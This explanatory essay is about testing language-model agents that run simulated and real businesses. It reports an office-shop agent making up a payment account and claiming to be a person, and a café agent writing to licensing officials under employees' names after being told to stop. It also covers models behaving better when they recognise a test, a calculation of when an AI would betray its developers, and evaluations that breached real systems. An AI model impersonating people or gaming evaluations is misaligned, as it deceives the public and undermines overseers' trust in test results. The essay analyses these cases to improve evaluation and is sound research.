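*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the first test. Language models ran a city of up to 1,000 households, along with its firms, government and central bank. The researchers checked for six patterns known from real economies and found all of them. These included Okun's law (unemployment tends to fall when output grows faster) and Engel's law (richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food).

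A simulator can produce such patterns for uninteresting reasons. SimCity requires every household to spend a minimum on certain essentials. If that minimum were $300 a month for food, a household with an income of $1,000 would have to spend at least 30% of it on food, while one with $3,000 could spend as little as 10%. Engel's law would then follow largely from the designers' rule. Two older simulators with hand-written rules also reproduce Okun's law, so passing that test doesn't show that a simulated economy works like a real one. Feng and colleagues say that they did not fit SimCity to real data and that it doesn't predict reality.

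It is harder to design a model to pass a forecasting test, provided that the results weren't used to build or train it. The test should compare the model's forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as "the same growth as last year", and should include years when something unusual happened. But even an excellent forecasting record can't rule out the failure that Lucas described. The simulator of the kettle shop's Friday sales could have correctly forecast how much the shop sold for years, as long as customers didn't expect the discounts.

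Only the third test deals with that problem directly, and its value depends on having a real result for comparison. Mi and colleagues could compare their borrowing experiment only with another model. The cash payments in Pokhara were a better test because economists have measured what real households do with such money, but the simulated town failed this test. For language-model agents, the real result should also be too recent to be in the model's training data. Otherwise the agents may repeat a published finding without being able to predict a new one.

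Most real experiments change conditions for only a few people or firms. Giving money to 20 people in a town shows how those people spend it, but not what happens to prices when everyone has more to spend. To test a pricing agent, a company could instead choose whole towns at random and use the agent in every shop it owns there. Rivals in those towns would then have a reason to respond, and the company could compare their prices and its own profits with the simulator's predictions. Each town would count as a single observation, though, so the company would need many towns. It would also need to run the experiment long enough for customers and rivals to adjust.

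## What has been observed when agents left the simulation

Language-model agents now run a few real businesses. These are case histories more than experiments, because nobody chose the businesses at random or set up a comparison group. But they expose agents to problems that no simulator designer thought to include.

### A shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, which made the simulated business Vending-Bench, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. The agent searched the web for products, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

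The agent lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When employees began asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

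At the end of March, the agent began claiming to be a person. It promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer, and tried to email Anthropic's security staff when employees objected. It returned to normal the next day, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Some of these problems had already appeared in the simulated shop. The 2025 Vending-Bench paper describes agents that forgot orders, misread delivery schedules and drifted into long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. But in that version an equation determined how much customers bought at each price. Customers couldn't ask for discounts, so an agent trained there would have had no practice in refusing them.

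The comparison is weak for both customers and suppliers. Anthropic's employees were unusual customers, since many immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. The suppliers were not fully real, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. The shop is therefore better evidence about real customers than about real suppliers.

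### What improved, and why it is hard to say

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the business did much better. Weeks with losses had largely disappeared, and the agent had added machines in New York and London. It ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic had not trained a model specifically for shopkeeping, so the improvement is not evidence that practice in a simulated shop works.

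One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and the delivery times it promised got longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the chief executive. That agent ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots, a risk that also applies to AI judges used in training.

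Nobody can separate the effects of the new models, tools, instructions and procedures, because the changes overlapped. The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would improve the shop's results even if its agent had learned nothing.

The employees who kept trying found new weaknesses. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* recounts a separate test, arranged by Anthropic, in which Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an agent into giving away its whole stock.

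A designer can add a haggling customer to a simulator after seeing one in a real shop, but few would have thought of onion contracts beforehand. Anthropic concludes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". That seems right for finding unknown problems, though a simulator is still useful for practising on known ones.

### A boutique and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. It signed a three-year lease on Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna found painters, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna also made staff scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

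People still do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants who greet customers and restock shelves. It is harder to tell how much they or the owners also decide. The agent, Luna, wrote Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, in which it claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to ask a "Board" when it gets stuck. The post responds to a request for logs of human and AI decisions, but it gives only a few examples chosen by the agent instead of a log.

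Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. About a month later, AP reported in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of the agent's budget remained. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that none of the café's dishes use. On some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

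Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told AP that the likely cause is the limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When an old order drops out of this window, the agent no longer knows it placed the order. Agents in Vending-Bench also forgot orders, so this failure carried over from the simulated business to a real one, though the model and the kind of shop were different.

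Other mistakes depended on details that a simulated shop can easily leave out. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The agent then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). If a simulator represents eggs only by their cost, price and demand, an agent can sell them without owning anything to cook them on.

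The most serious incident involved an alcohol licence. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, on the theory that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. A reward based on the café's bank balance would not penalise this, and might favour it if the licence arrived sooner.

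In *EcoGym*, Gemini 3 Pro earned more than any other model in the simulated vending shop. The café may use a different version of Gemini, and unlike the vending shop, it sells fresh food, employs people and needs licences. The café's troubles therefore show that a high score in the vending shop is weak evidence that a model can run a café, but they don't show that *EcoGym* ranked the models wrongly.

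### Skyfall AI's claims and results

The startup Skyfall AI set out to move from a game to real companies. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software business for up to $1 million and use AI to double the business's revenue within six months. People would only sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems and payment accounts, and file tax and regulatory papers.

Pasupalak said that Skyfall started with RollerCoaster Tycoon, a video game about running an amusement park. In a quotation reprinted by Bluewin, a Swiss news site, he said the AI's success in the game made Skyfall confident that the AI could operate within a simulated company. The next step, he said, was to buy a real company.

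Skyfall's own published research is much less encouraging. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) tested leading AI agents in a park simulator of the same kind. Human experts did 11.4 times as well as the agents on the easy setting and 15.3 times as well on the medium one. The agents were weak at planning far ahead, learning from little experience and handling uncertainty, all of which matter in a real company. Pasupalak may have meant a different, unpublished system, but the paper provides no evidence that such a system succeeded.

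By November 2026, Skyfall AI had bought three businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports results that Skyfall supplied, and a Skyfall press release gives the periods they cover.

| Business | Time under the agents | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Over two months | Monthly revenue up 127.7% |
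| Second | Over two months | Monthly revenue 3% below its level at purchase |
| Third | One week | Too early to report |

The first result is a real outcome if the figures are right, but several other explanations are possible. Skyfall measures the growth over "the last quarter", but the agents had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before they took over. Revenue can also rise while a business loses money, for instance through heavy advertising. Skyfall gives percentages without amounts, so the business may have gained thousands of customers or only a few.

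The revenue growth may also have been luck. If one in ten small software businesses would more than double its revenue in a quarter anyway, the chance of at least one success among two would be 19%. Skyfall plans to buy five more. Among eight businesses, the chance would be 57%, so a single success would be even weaker evidence unless Skyfall also reported the results of the other seven.

The second business had been losing revenue for five years, and Skyfall says it has now stabilised and is attracting new customers. The agents may have caused this, but two months is a short time to judge a five-year trend, and there is no similar business left under human management for comparison.

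People also do more than the July plan allowed. The owner now sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. For example, an owner can let the agents issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the businesses weaker evidence of what the agents can do alone.

Steve has its own simulator, a program built from the business's records that relates customers, product use, revenue and costs. Before spending money on advertising, the agents can use it to compare a cheap campaign that attracts many visitors with one aimed at likely buyers. They then check the forecast against actual sales and correct the program. Han and colleagues found that almost no economic simulators are regularly corrected in this way.

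The forecasts could be more informative than the revenue figures. Some come with a stated confidence, so outsiders could check whether forecasts given 80% confidence came true about 80% of the time. Skyfall says it will publish dashboards of each business's goals, decisions and results. But it withholds the businesses' names, which makes it hard for anyone else to confirm the sales.

The agents also change their own instructions and code. During a website update, two agents kept passing the same task back and forth, and one of them lacked the access to finish it. The system then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Skyfall calls this recursive self-improvement, although fixing one coordination fault is a modest example of it.

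### When the agent can tell that it is a simulation

A simulated company can have realistic customers and a correct reward and still give a misleading score, because the agent can respond to anything it observes, including signs of a test. These signs might be customers who always answer within a second or a supplier with no trace on the web. An agent that has learned to be careful in tests may be less careful elsewhere. An agent may also take more risks in a test than it would elsewhere, because it expects no real harm.

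In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI measured how often a model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly, so models may behave well in tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested.

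This distorts test scores. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, it breaks the rules in 9.8% of all tests. If it recognises 20.6%, the figure falls to 7.9%. The agent appears to have improved by about a fifth, but its conduct in real situations hasn't changed. Written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of test recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without acting on it.

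Some people hope to use the same uncertainty for safety. If a powerful AI could never be sure that training had ended, it might keep behaving well in case its developers were still testing it.

A critic of this idea argues that a superintelligent AI would recognise reality, because no simulation could match it. The real world is large enough to explain where the AI and its makers came from. It contains far more computing power than the AI uses, which the AI could verify by experiment. It also reacts in ways that are hard to fake. For example, if the AI made brilliant trades on a stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow within a day. The real world's basic laws are also simple, while simulations are full of arbitrary rules and glitches.

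To hide all this, the developers would have to alter the AI's mind to falsify the results of its checks. The AI would know that they did such things, since the plan depends on making it doubt what it sees, and it could test for tampering. For example, it could factor a very large number and use the answer throughout its other reasoning, so that a false answer would cause visible errors. The critic thinks that anyone who understood a mind well enough to defeat such checks could build a safe AI directly instead of having to fool one.

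An AI that is unsure whether it is still in a test may still betray its developers. Let p be the probability it gives to being in a test, G what it would gain by betraying them in reality, and L what it would lose by doing so in a test. The AI can expect to gain from betrayal if (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently if p < G/(G + L). If G is nine times L, the AI has to be more than 90% sure that it is in a test before it can expect to do better by obeying.

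The argument concerns a superintelligence, but present models may notice flaws in a simulation even though they can't measure the computing power of the universe. The agent in Anthropic's office shop, for example, noticed that it was using Slack when it had been told it was using email. The shop was a real business, so a real setting can also look artificial, and an agent may misjudge its situation in either direction.

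The standard for testing a shopkeeping agent is lower than the one the critic has in mind. The simulated shop only has to seem real until the test ends, whereas the safety plan requires the real world to seem simulated for as long as the AI exists. Authentic records and irregular customers can help make the shop seem real. But longer and more varied runs, which matter most for a business, give the agent more chances to notice a flaw.

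### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The tests were meant to stay inside an artificial setting, but nothing effectively separated that setting from real systems.

Developers have to enforce the separation between simulated and real systems outside the agent, by restricting what it can reach, checking those restrictions before each run and watching for any contact with outside systems. Making the agent better at telling simulated systems from real ones is not enough, because it can still mistake a real system for a simulated one and harm it. These controls are even more necessary in a training environment than in a single test, because training may involve thousands of attempts with no person watching each one.

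Agents that run real businesses need limits for the same reason. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic gave the agent a web browser but no way to pay, so a person had to approve every purchase.

### What a field comparison should record

A sound comparison would run the same agent, with the same model, tools and instructions, in the simulator and in several real businesses. Before the real trial, the developer would publish the simulator's forecasts of profit and sales, and its predicted ranking of several policies, including the current manager's. The developer would also have to fix the trial's length and stopping rules in advance, or it could end the trial after a good month.

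The records should then cover at least the following.

- Full accounts would include wages, rent, refunds, store credits, wasted stock and computing costs. The café's sales alone say little about whether it was viable.
- A log of human help would give the time, reason and cost of every intervention. If a shop reports a monthly profit of $2,000 but received 60 hours of unpaid help worth $30 an hour, its profit was really $200.
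- Customers' and suppliers' messages would show how often people tried to trick the agent, and whether they stopped because it had improved or because they had lost interest.
- A list of broken rules would include those that did no financial harm, such as letters sent under someone else's name.
- The agent's reasoning, where available, would show how often it suspected a test in each setting.

Developers should try to reproduce each real failure in the simulator. If the agent gives away stock to a persistent customer, the developer can rebuild that conversation and run the same agent through it 100 times. If the simulator can't represent the conversation, it is missing something important. If the agent usually refuses in the rebuilt version, either the real failure was rare or the copy lacks whatever persuaded the agent. After correcting the simulator, the developer has to test its predictions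 on new businesses, because the simulator will do well on the cases used to correct it.

Random assignment can make even a small trial informative. Suppose a company buys eight similar businesses, picks four at random for the agent and leaves the other four with human managers. There are 70 ways to choose four out of eight, so if the agent makes no difference, the chance that its four businesses will be the four most profitable is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. The company would have to count any business that closed during the trial and report all eight results, whatever they were.
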